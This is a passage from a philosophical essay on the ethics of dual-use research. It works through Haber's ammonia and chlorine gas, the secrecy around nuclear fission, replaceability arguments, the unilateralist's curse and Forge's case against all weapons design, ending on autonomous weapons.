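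Haber could have claimed that he did not intend to kill anyone at Ypres either, because he only wanted the soldiers to run. Uniacke suggests testing such claims by asking whether the person would still have achieved their aim if nobody had been harmed. Suppose a driver whose brakes fail swerves away from children on a crossing and towards one pedestrian. If the pedestrian happens to escape, the driver has still done everything she meant to do. Perhaps Haber would also have been satisfied if every soldier had fled unhurt, although Falkenhayn's request makes it hard to believe that the high command would have been.

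The condition about means makes this excuse largely irrelevant, because the soldiers fled from gas that was choking them, and the plan worked through that effect. The philosopher Warren Quinn restated the doctrine so that harm needs more justification when the agent deliberately involves the victims in order to gain something from their involvement. The driver gains nothing from the pedestrian's presence, but Haber's plan required men in the trenches to breathe chlorine or run from it. The benefits of fertiliser did not depend on anyone firing shells.

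The traditional ban on using harm as a means applies no matter how much good the harm would do. If the victims at Ypres had been civilians, the ban would have ruled out the attack even if it had ended the war in a week and saved millions of lives. The attack could still have been justified under the weak form's inequality. But the victims were soldiers, so people who accept deliberate killing in war cannot use the ban to condemn the attack, and for them more depends on whether the expected good was great enough.

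The expected benefit of gas was a shorter war, but Haber had poor grounds for expecting one. According to his biographer Margit Szöllösi-Janze, whom Friedrich and James quote, he believed gas could shorten the war only if it ended before the enemy developed protection and worse gases of its own. For this reason, he opposed using mustard gas in 1917 unless Germany could win within a year. The same reasoning counted against using chlorine in 1915, when the army was not ready to exploit a breakthrough and a few people warned that the Allies would retaliate, which they did within months. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million, and had given neither side much advantage.

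Haber's agreement with BASF should be judged separately from his invention. In 1909 he could say that he had at most foreseen military use, without intending it. In January 1915 he was arranging the supply of explosives and wanted the army to fire them. Anyone who thinks Germany's war was unjust can therefore blame him for the agreement without blaming him for the invention.

### Harm that someone else does

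Uniacke does not regard dual use as a standard case of double effect. In standard cases the agent causes the harm directly and is almost certain that it will happen, as when the driver hits the pedestrian. Misuse depends on another person's choice and is often only a possibility.

Uniacke thinks the doctrine can in principle cover harm done by someone else. Suppose the Gestapo threatens to kill a hostage unless a woman reveals where a Jewish family is hiding. If she refuses, she foresees the hostage's death but does not intend it. Unlike a maker, though, she does not supply the means of killing. Uniacke's example of a bartender serving a customer who later drives drunk is closer to the maker's position. She concludes that people have a strong duty, though not an absolute one, not to provide others with the means of doing harm. This is plausible, but it comes from her account of enabling and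 not from the doctrine's four conditions, which do not settle how far another person's free choice reduces the maker's responsibility.

The conditions about intention and means also rule out very little in dual-use cases. A well-meaning maker does not want the misuse, and her good result does not depend on it. A researcher who discovers a cheap way to make viruses meets both conditions as easily as Haber did in 1909, although her discovery might lead to far more deaths. Whether the doctrine permits the work then depends almost entirely on whether the good is great enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of the doctrine find this condition vague and think that other principles provide the actual justification, and I think they are right about dual use.

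Uniacke insists that the condition is not a full calculation of harms and benefits. An act that passes is permissible, but it need not be the best option or a duty. The condition still lets good uses justify a foreseen harm, which the strong form of the dual-use argument rules out. A defender of the strong form can therefore use only the condition that the act not be wrong in itself, and has to show that making the capability is wrong however people use it. Nobody could show that about ammonia, though the claim is more plausible for weapons, which people make in order to harm.

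### Benefits that nobody could count in 1909

In *Award ceremony speech* (1920), A. G. Ekstrand presented Haber's Nobel Prize for work "of the greatest benefit to mankind". He talked about soil and human nutrition but mentioned neither explosives nor gas. Most of the benefit he praised came later. In 2019 Haber's ammonia process fed more than twice as many people as had been alive in 1909.

The good that came from Haber's invention does not by itself justify his choice, because a bad choice can turn out well, as when a man bets his family's savings on a horse that wins. The billions of people fed are evidence that the invention was good for the world, but they could not have been Haber's reason in 1909. He could have foreseen the kind of benefit, since Crookes had described the problem eleven years earlier, but not its size.

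Anyone who credits a maker with unforeseeable benefits must also count unforeseeable harms against him. Erisman lists several harms that Haber could not have expected, including polluted air and water and the loss of species. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, and only 17 million tonnes ended up in food that people ate. Erisman also links the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the twentieth century's wars. That figure far overstates the harm the process added, because armies without Haber's ammonia would have used other sources of nitrogen or other ways of killing. The number of people the process fed should be lowered for a similar reason, since farmers could also have used other sources of nitrogen.

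A maker might reply that useful knowledge usually does more good than anyone predicts, so she can expect some benefits she cannot name. That is reasonable if the record of similar work supports it, but the same record will include unexpected harms. Without evidence that the unexpected effects are mostly good, they are not a reason to go ahead.

Given what he could have known in 1909, Haber was justified in going ahead with ammonia synthesis. Farmers already depended on saltpetre, a mineral that might run out, and cheap ammonia would help them every year, in war or peace. The military danger that Ostwald had described required a long war, a blockade and a further chemical process that still worked poorly. Haber ought to have considered this danger, and a careful chemist might have put the risk of such a war quite high. But Germany could already make explosives from saltpetre, and other chemists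 were working on other ways to capture nitrogen, so refusing would have removed only part of the danger.

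## The atomic bomb and the reply that someone else would build it

Haber could have defended himself by saying that someone else would do the work anyway, a reply known as replaceability. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a more urgent version of this reply, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one.

### Szilard's secret patent

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just escaped to England from Nazi persecution, was wondering how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a neutron could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and so on. Such a chain reaction might run a power station or cause an explosion.

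Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, explains that a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict what others did with his work. Patents are normally public, so Szilard asked the government to keep his patent secret, and warned it of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Coombes (1935), the War Office's director of artillery, replied that there appeared to be no reason for secrecy as far as the War Office was concerned. The Admiralty took the patent instead.

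The patent would not have helped anybody build a bomb. Although Szilard foresaw the danger, he knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction, and the reactions he described, with beryllium and carbon, do not work. Hiding his ideas therefore protected very little, because any well-equipped laboratory might discover the fact he was missing. Szilard understood this, and in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists, however, thought his chain reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy.

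By December 1938 he had given up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium.

### The attempt to keep fission out of the journals

The splitting of uranium, called fission, could sustain a chain reaction only if each breaking nucleus released enough new neutrons. Szilard, then in New York, wanted to keep any findings on this from the Germans. He sent word of his concern to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration* (1969), that he and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi was thinking only of the probability,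 while Rabi was also considering the size of the harm.

In March 1939 Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons released by fission in one afternoon, and Fermi's group found them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them. Then a Paris team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published the same discovery. Szilard still thought secrecy worthwhile, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

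Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington promised to cooperate, but Joliot refused. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr cooperated, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret.

Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, suggests that a single published letter put Joliot off the pact. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. He also thought that others would break the pact, and that his team would then lose the credit and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. An inaccurate American press release had persuaded his team that the Washington group had already announced their result. In an April letter to Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle of a pact but insisted that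 it cover every laboratory able to do the research.

Joliot could foresee a bomb, but he thought it was many years away, if it was possible at all. He was right about the kind of bomb that physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large amount of the rare form uranium-235.

In its next paper, on 22 April, Joliot's team estimated between three and four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.) After reading it, George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. So Joliot's decision to publish made a difference. It is less clear whether it did harm on balance, because silence would have delayed the British as well as the Germans, and German physicists could have tried to measure the neutrons themselves.

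Joliot published because he believed others would do so anyway, and his decision also helped make that belief true. The Columbia physicists had been holding back their papers, and they released them after he refused to do the same.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson then found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he agreed when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave it up for deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin,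 persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, who decided what to print. But Soviet physicists noticed that famous American names had vanished from the journals, and they guessed why.

### Insurance against a German bomb

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research from the Germans, he was also urging the American government to pursue it. He drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Both efforts served Szilard's main aim, which was to prevent Hitler from being the only one with a bomb.

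The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to a similar view more reluctantly. In 1939, his first reflex was to put the idea of a bomb out of his mind. According to The Independent, he later explained that he feared someone would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He came to believe that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if the Allies had one too, and joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied programme to build one.

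For such scientists the bomb was a kind of insurance. Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to uncertainty about Germany combined with fear of the worst case. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never built an industrial programme. This does not prove that the Allied scientists were wrong to begin, just as insuring a house is not a mistake if it never burns down. In 1939 a German bomb was reasonable to fear, and if the scientists had refused, the Allies would have had no answer to one.

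But a fire insurance policy ends when the danger has passed, and it can't harm anyone else. The bomb remained after the German threat ended, and it belonged to governments with other plans for it. Forge therefore uses it in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* to illustrate how scientists lose control of weapons they make for an emergency.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

In early 1944 Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published in 1985, Rotblat recalls a deep sense that this betrayed an ally. He could already see that a bomb required an enormous effort and doubted that Germany would manage it, but he worried that the Germans might find a shortcut. Towards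 the end of the year he learned that they had abandoned their project. He asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

The story may be a little too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to visit Joliot, by then a known Communist, and it suited the British to remove all non-British members from their team. In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Stan Norris points out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner with Groves, so the news about Germany probably mattered more to him than Groves's remark.

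Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the bomb. The project had plenty of other physicists, and security officers forbade him to tell them why he was leaving, so he could not persuade anyone to follow. Many others had also joined because of Germany, and if all of them had left, the project might have suffered badly. He later recalled that the most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about it.

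In 1939, "someone else would build it" meant that Hitler might, which was a reason to build the bomb first. By the end of 1944, it meant only that the Americans would finish the bomb without Rotblat, which gave him no reason to stay, even though leaving would not stop them.

### The Franck Report and Wiener's letter

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, the bomb was almost ready, and a government committee had advised using it on Japan without warning. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, objected. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for the use of their discoveries, but that the danger was now too great for that. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

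The Franck Report predicted the arms race with some accuracy. It said that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940, and that secrecy could not protect America for more than a few years. It suggested that other nations might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

So Franck and colleagues accepted that someone else would build the bomb, but they still thought America's choices mattered. They argued that if governments could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack on a city would destroy the trust they needed. If they could not, any early display of the bomb would start the race at once, and America would do better to delay the race while it built up its lead. At this stage, however, the scientists could only advise, and the government ignored them.

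After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of one of his wartime papers, and Wiener refused. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener expected guided missiles to kill civilians. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and that anyone who spread information about a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use the weapon.

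Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so he could only protest "pro forma". He could still withhold future work, and he declared that he did not expect to publish any more that could do damage in the hands of militarists. Even this may have prevented little, since the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had independently developed much of the same theory of prediction. But other scientists could read Wiener's reasons and act on them, while Rotblat had to keep his own reasons to himself.

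### George and the keener chemist

The best-known philosophical example of replaceability comes from Bernard Williams's essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist without those scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

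The calculation behind the colleague's advice is simple:

difference made = value of the outcome if George acts − value of the outcome if his replacement acts

Suppose the laboratory's weapons would kill an expected 1,000 people if the rival took the job, 700 if George took it and worked slowly, and 600 if the post stayed empty. George would then save 300 expected lives by making weapons, because the rival would otherwise take the job. Someone who forgot about the rival would compare George with an empty post and say that he had added 100 deaths.

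The result depends on how likely the rival is to get the job. If that probability is r, refusing leads to 1,000r + 600(1 − r) expected deaths, which equals 700 when r is 25 per cent. George should take the job if r is higher than 25 per cent and refuse if it is lower. Williams's older chemist is certain about the rival, but few people in George's position could be.

An equally fast and skilful replacement would have done the same good. So someone who says she isn't to blame for misuse because someone else would have done the work cannot claim credit for the lives her work saves.

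Williams agrees that a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, must tell George to take the job. He thinks this answer is wrong, and that utilitarians are also wrong to find it obvious. In his view, each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he has built his life around. If he must give it up whenever somebody else's plans mean that doing so would have better results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on his integrity.

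The 300 people in the example might reply that George's integrity harms them greatly. Williams does not think integrity outweighs everything. In his companion example, Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and all twenty will die if he refuses. Williams supposes that Jim should probably shoot. So he gives George a strong reason to refuse, but one that enough lives could outweigh. He also does not rule out that George, after ten years in a weapons laboratory, might become as keen on the work as his rival.

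### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Jonathan Glover used this excuse as the title of a 1975 paper. He separates two claims that people tend to treat as one: that one person's contribution is too small to matter, and that the same thing would happen without it.

He answers the first with an imagined case. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again go hungry, yet none of them could notice what any one bandit took. If a loss too small to notice counted as nothing, the second raid would have harmed nobody, which is absurd. Glover concludes that such a loss counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. By the same reasoning, a scientist who does a thousandth of the work on a weapon cannot treat that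 contribution as nothing.

This does not answer a bandit who says that another man was waiting to steal the same beans. Glover answers that claim by appealing to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. He has little sympathy for refusing when it achieves nothing, and he suspects that people who refuse anyway are too possessive about their own virtue. I think this is unfair to Rotblat, who had no good reason left to make the bomb and did not need to show that leaving would stop it.

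### What the calculation leaves out

A maker can use the calculation only if she knows what her rival will do, but in an arms race each side is guessing about the other. *Are you really in a race?* compares the Manhattan Project with the American missile programme of the late 1950s, which rested on fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes the same missile scare but grants that not all such sprints are mistaken. Still, when two countries each build a weapon only because they expect the other to, both can end up with one that neither wanted. The calculation also treats the rival's plans as fixed, although starting a project may persuade the rival to start one too.

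Timing can matter even if someone else would certainly build the same thing. Suppose a weapon kills 1,000 people a year until a defence arrives on a date that the maker cannot affect. Building it a year earlier then adds 1,000 deaths. The American physicists needed to hide the carbon result only until the war ended. Timing matters for benefits too, so delaying a vaccine by a year also leads to more deaths.

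A group can also do a wrong that no member could have prevented alone. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman changes whether the victim dies, so if we judge each only by the difference he makes, we can blame neither. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. If every physicist at Los Alamos was replaceable, each could have said that staying made no difference, but together they built the bomb. It is harder to say what a single member should do on this view, but she at least has a reason to organise a joint refusal, as Szilard tried to do.

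### The unilateralist's curse

A single defector can end joint restraint. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each release a capability, and nobody can undo a release. Each judges whether release would do more good than harm, and each may be mistaken. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits or missed a danger.

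If five laboratories have all found the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten laboratories it is 65 per cent. To bring the risk for five laboratories down to 10 per cent, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2 per cent. Developers who release AI models with downloadable weights are in the same position as these laboratories today.

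The paper's general advice, the principle of conformity, is that people in this situation should be less ready to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can do this in several ways:

- They can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each can ask what it would mean if her own decision turned out to be the decisive one. It would mean that everybody else had looked at the question and held back, which is a reason to think she has made a mistake.
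- They can defer to a vote or to an institution with authority over all of them.

A majority vote helps a great deal in the example. For the vote to go wrong, at least three of the five laboratories would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent.

Replaceability and the unilateralist's curse lead to opposite advice. A laboratory that knows four others have the same result may think its own restraint is pointless. But if the other four have had the result for months without publishing it, their silence is evidence that publishing is a bad idea.

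One objection is that the lone dissenter is sometimes right. If four timid laboratories withheld a finding that would save thousands of lives, a fifth that conformed would withhold it too. Requiring everyone's consent would be especially bad. If publication were right and each of the five laboratories independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognise that the same curse applies when any one person can block a good project. Majority voting guards against both errors, but only if the laboratories' mistakes are largely independent, since laboratories that share a wrong theory are likely to make the same mistake.

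The events of 1939 fit the model only in part. Joliot was among those who thought a bomb unlikely, and his decision settled the matter for everyone. But he also worried about credit and money, and better reasoning about probabilities would not have removed those worries. Szilard planned to protect credit by having journals record who had submitted first, and in 1940 he suggested paying young physicists for the papers they held back. Breit's committee went further and took the decision away from individual physicists. It had advantages that few later schemes had: a small field, a few cooperative editors and a war that frightened everyone. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

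## The Kalashnikov rifle and the case against all weapons research

Mikhail Kalashnikov, like many of the physicists at Los Alamos, became a weapons designer because of Nazi Germany. His rifle, the AK-47, has killed more people than all weapons of mass destruction combined, according to Smith in the magazine The Engineer. Forge wrote about Kalashnikov's doubts while arguing that nobody should design weapons at all. Forge gives the most thorough defence of the strong form of the dual-use argument, though only for weapons.

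### From pride to doubt

Kalashnikov was born in 1919, the seventeenth child of peasants whom Stalin's government later deported to Siberia. He had about seven years of schooling and was driving a tank when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. A bullet went through his shoulder, and during six months in hospital he listened to other soldiers complain about rifles that jammed. He started designing guns as soon as he got out. He finished the AK-47 in 1947, and the Soviet army made it standard issue in 1949, four years after the war ended. Some commentators think he contributed little to the design, and the army might well have adopted a rival's rifle if he had never designed one. But he accepted credit for the rifle, of which about 100 million have been made, and in old age he wondered whether he was also to blame for the deaths it caused.

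For a long time Kalashnikov said he should not be blamed for how others used his rifle. In 2006 he told The Times, in remarks quoted by Forge, that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but that it distressed him to see peaceful people killed with them. He calmed himself by remembering that he had wanted to protect his country. When a reporter asked him in 2007 how he could sleep at night, he answered "I sleep well" and blamed politicians for resorting to violence, according to The Conversation's *What is the deadliest weapon of the 20th century?* He also complained of seeing his rifle on television in the hands of "these bin Ladens", and said he would rather have invented something for farmers, such as a lawnmower.

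In April 2013, eight months before his death, Kalashnikov wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church (The Tablet, *Russian patriarch hailed Kalashnikov as patriotic*). "My spiritual pain is unbearable," he wrote, in the English version that New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) quotes. He asked whether he was to blame for the deaths of people shot with his rifle, "even if they were enemies" (HuffPost, 2014). In 2006 only the deaths of peaceful people had troubled him, but now he was also asking about the soldiers he had designed the rifle to kill. His daughter believed that a priest had helped him with the letter, so some of the wording may not be his own.

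Kirill replied that the ill-intentioned people who used the weapon to harm others were responsible, not its inventor, according to Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014). Agricola had defended metals in the same way, but the defence suits metals better. Someone who shoots a villager with an AK-47 may be a murderer, but he is using the rifle exactly as its designer meant it to work, whereas the maker of a ploughshare never meant it to kill.

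### Forge's premises

Forge (2012), in *Designed to Kill*, makes his case at book length. He gives a shorter version in an exchange with Jai Galliott, who studies military technology at the University of New South Wales: *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). With some help from his 2007 article on Kalashnikov, the argument runs as follows:

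1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm them, unless the harm is justified. Forge calls this the "means principle".
3. Weapons designers knowingly provide the means to harm.
4. The only justification for doing so is good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
5. Other people can copy a design at any time and in any place, so its designer cannot know how they will use it.
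6. No designer can therefore have the good reason she needs, and designing weapons is always wrong.

Forge uses the means principle to answer an excuse from J, an imaginary weapons scientist. J accepts that harming people is wrong but points out that she only does experiments and calculations, and that no person or animal gets hurt in her laboratory. Forge agrees that she harms nobody herself, but she works in a weapons laboratory and knows that the whole point of a weapon is to kill people and destroy things.

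Under the fourth premise, defence and deterrence can count in a weapon's favour. Forge therefore accepts that the good a weapon does could justify designing it, if the designer had good reason to expect enough good. He reaches the strong form by arguing that designers never have such a reason.

He also says that weapons research is wrong because of "unforeseeable wrongful uses". He presumably means that a designer can be fairly sure there will be some wrongful uses but cannot foresee which, just as insurers know that some houses will burn down but not which ones. If he meant that no wrongful use could be foreseen, the claim would be odd, since people are not usually to blame for what nobody could have foreseen.

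### Tanks and designs for tanks

Forge accepts that making weapons can be right. He thinks Soviet factories were altogether justified in supplying T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. But the Soviet Union later used other tanks of the same design to suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. A tank wears out, but anyone with the plans and a suitable factory can keep building more. His oldest example, which he gave in 2007, is the onager, a one-armed catapult that the defenders of Syracuse used in 212 BC and that enthusiasts still build from the original plans.

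The T-34 supports Forge's conclusion less than it seems to. The fourth premise requires good reason to expect that a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. When Forge applies it, he asks instead for good reason to expect that all the design's uses will be justified, which the premise does not require and hardly any designer could have. The two uprisings killed a few thousand people, and Germany's war against the Soviet Union killed more than twenty million. A tank that helped to end that war may have prevented much more harm than it did in Berlin and Budapest. A full account would also have to include the Korean War, which began in 1950 when North Korea invaded the South with T-34s. Including it makes the overall balance hard to estimate, but the tank may still have prevented at least as much harm as it caused.

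Most designs also become less dangerous with age, as the onager has, so a designer whose country is in danger can reasonably think more about the next ten years than about the next thousand. She should not rely on this too much, though, because the AK-47 is nearly eighty years old and the armed forces of more than 50 countries still use it.

### Whether any weapon is purely defensive

Forge denies that any weapon is useful only for defence. If some were, a designer could work on those without worrying about who copied them. Anti-missile systems look like the best candidates, and Ronald Reagan seemed to want his "Star Wars" system of the 1980s as a shield against a Soviet first strike. The Soviets, by all accounts, thought it would let America strike first and then shoot down the few Soviet missiles left to retaliate. A shield can help aggressors to attack because it protects them from the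 other side's response.

He gives similar answers about precision and deterrence. A guided bomb makes it easier for a pilot to destroy a bridge and spare the hospital beside it, but it also makes it easier for a terrorist to hit the hospital. NATO used nuclear cruise missiles to deter the armies of the Warsaw Pact. After the Cold War, the Americans fitted such missiles with conventional warheads and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

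Forge is right that an aggressor can find a use for any weapon, but some weapons help aggressors much less than others. A minefield off a country's own coast is more useful for stopping an invasion than for starting one. Someone who weighs harm against benefit has good reason to prefer working on such mines to working on bombers, but Forge's argument rules out both. In *Weapons for pacifism*, Henschke even suggests there may be a moral duty to design pacifist weapons. One system he examines is a space defence like Star Wars, which is a doubtful candidate if the Soviets had reason to see it as part of an attack.

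### How Forge's view hardened

Forge did not always want a total ban. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he said that his account was not absolutist. It allowed weapons research if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause.

In 2007 Forge wrote that he would like to endorse refusing weapons research in all circumstances. But he ended by advising scientists only to refuse it in peacetime. They might do it when their country faced an immediate threat of aggression, provided they formed a collective, kept the patents and licensed their designs to the state until the danger had passed. The state would then have to destroy any leftover weapons. Forge expected readers to call this utopian, and they would be right. Szilard once held a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, but it gave him no say over the bombing of Hiroshima.

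By 2012 Forge was arguing that every attempt to justify weapons research fails. Leveringhaus summarises Forge's second book on the subject, from 2019, as claiming that such research is neither permissible nor excusable. A wrong act is excusable if the person is not to blame, perhaps because she could not have known better. In 2007 Forge had offered Kalashnikov an excuse of this kind, saying that in 1946 it was not yet clear how far the use of weapons could depart from their original purpose. That was generous, since Tartaglia could have seen the same problem in 1537, when he printed a book for Christian gunners that anyone could buy. In the 2021 debate Forge called for a ban on all weapons research and concluded that a moral person does not take part in it.

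Forge's principle hardly changed over these years, but he became convinced that nobody could satisfy it. The later view is more consistent, because an emergency gives a designer a better reason to start work but does not stop others from copying the design afterwards, as Forge himself had said about the atomic bomb.

The ban does not depend on pacifism. Someone can believe that a country may fight a just war with the weapons it has and build more of them, and still agree with Forge that nobody should design new ones. Leveringhaus (2021), in his *Foreword* to the journal issue that contains the debate, remarks that philosophers have written much more about when soldiers may use force than about the technology they use. He thinks they have assumed that weapons are a mere technicality once the rules of war are right. Forge's argument is a good reason to doubt this, because a design lasts longer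 than the war that justified it.

### What designers are responsible for

Forge holds a weapon's designer responsible for providing a means to kill, but for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that people would use her weapon in the conflict where they occurred. He rejects the view that designers are responsible for every killing with their weapons, which would make Kalashnikov answerable for millions of deaths. In the first two years of the Second World War, German infantrymen carried a Mauser carbine that dated from 1898. The Einsatzgruppen, the squads that murdered at least a million people after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, carried it too. Forge thinks nobody could hold Paul Mauser responsible for those murders, though on his view Mauser still did wrong by designing the gun.

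This suggests an answer to the question Kalashnikov put to the patriarch. He was not to blame for every death, but he was responsible for providing the means and for deaths in any conflict where he had reason to expect his rifle to be used. He also had better reason than most designers to expect unjust uses, because the government he was arming had deported his family. Refusing to work for Stalin might have been dangerous, which could excuse him but would not make the work right.

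Forge does not always keep to this distinction. In his last reply to Galliott, he says that Kalashnikov could not have known in 1941 that his rifle would help to suppress dissent in East Germany in 1953, but is still responsible, along with others. By Forge's own test, which is more plausible than this reply, Kalashnikov would be responsible for the rifle but not for the deaths in East Germany. Galliott also complains that Forge allows no degrees of responsibility, although many people work on any modern weapon. Forge answers that blame has degrees but responsibility does not.

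### Purposes, cars and trucks

Forge defines an artefact's primary purpose as what its designer designed it to do. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or injure people by shooting them. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. For example, a guard can stop a robbery by pointing a rifle at the robbers, but only because rifles kill. A secondary purpose is accidental, as when soldiers cheer up a barrack room by sticking a long-stemmed flower in a rifle barrel. Kalashnikov preferred to say that he had designed his rifle to defend his country. In Forge's terms, defence is a derivative purpose, because the rifle could defend the country only by killing people or threatening to.

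These distinctions matter most in Forge's reply to the objection that his argument would condemn cars. Galliott points out that cars kill people too, and that we regulate their design and their drivers without banning new designs. He thinks Forge's reasoning, applied to all technology, could lead to the end of industrial society. According to Forge, David Resnik had already made the same criticism in a 2014 review of *Designed to Kill*.

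Forge replies that if a terrorist uses a Mack truck to kill people, nobody would hold the truck's designer responsible. Trucks are for hauling heavy goods, and using one as a weapon is a secondary purpose. Designers are always responsible for the primary purpose of what they design, but not always for other uses, and he claims that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill. (He must mean to kill people, since mousetraps kill too.)

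This is a good answer to the objection. Forge argues that only people who provide the means to harm have to justify themselves by the harm they prevent, and truck designers do not provide such means in his sense. But another explanation is that designing trucks is acceptable because they do so much good. Trucks carry most of what people in rich countries eat, and a defender of the weak form would say that this outweighs the deaths.

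An imaginary product helps separate these explanations. Suppose a company invents a cleaning spray that works slightly better than existing ones, but anyone can turn it into nerve gas by adding vinegar. Its primary purpose is innocent, but selling it would plainly be wrong because the danger is enormous and the benefit tiny. Forge can accept this, since he never says that only weapons are wrong to make, but he would need a different argument to explain why the spray is wrong.

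The line between weapons and other technology is also less clear than the contrast between rifles and trucks suggests. In 2007 Forge counted the command and communications equipment that weapons require as a product of weapons research. He also named Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, as someone who designed a weapon because his country was in dire threat. But radar's primary purpose is to detect things. If the ban covers radar, it must depend on more than whether a thing's primary purpose is to kill. If the ban doesn't cover radar, it exempts a lot of military research.

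### Safer autonomous weapons

Galliott and Forge were mainly debating lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Some philosophers worry that nobody would be responsible if such a weapon selected and killed civilians. Galliott replies that its designers would still bear some responsibility, because they know their programming may be imperfect and other people may misuse the weapon. Forge holds that the wrong has been done before anyone deploys the weapon, because a new way of harming people already exists.

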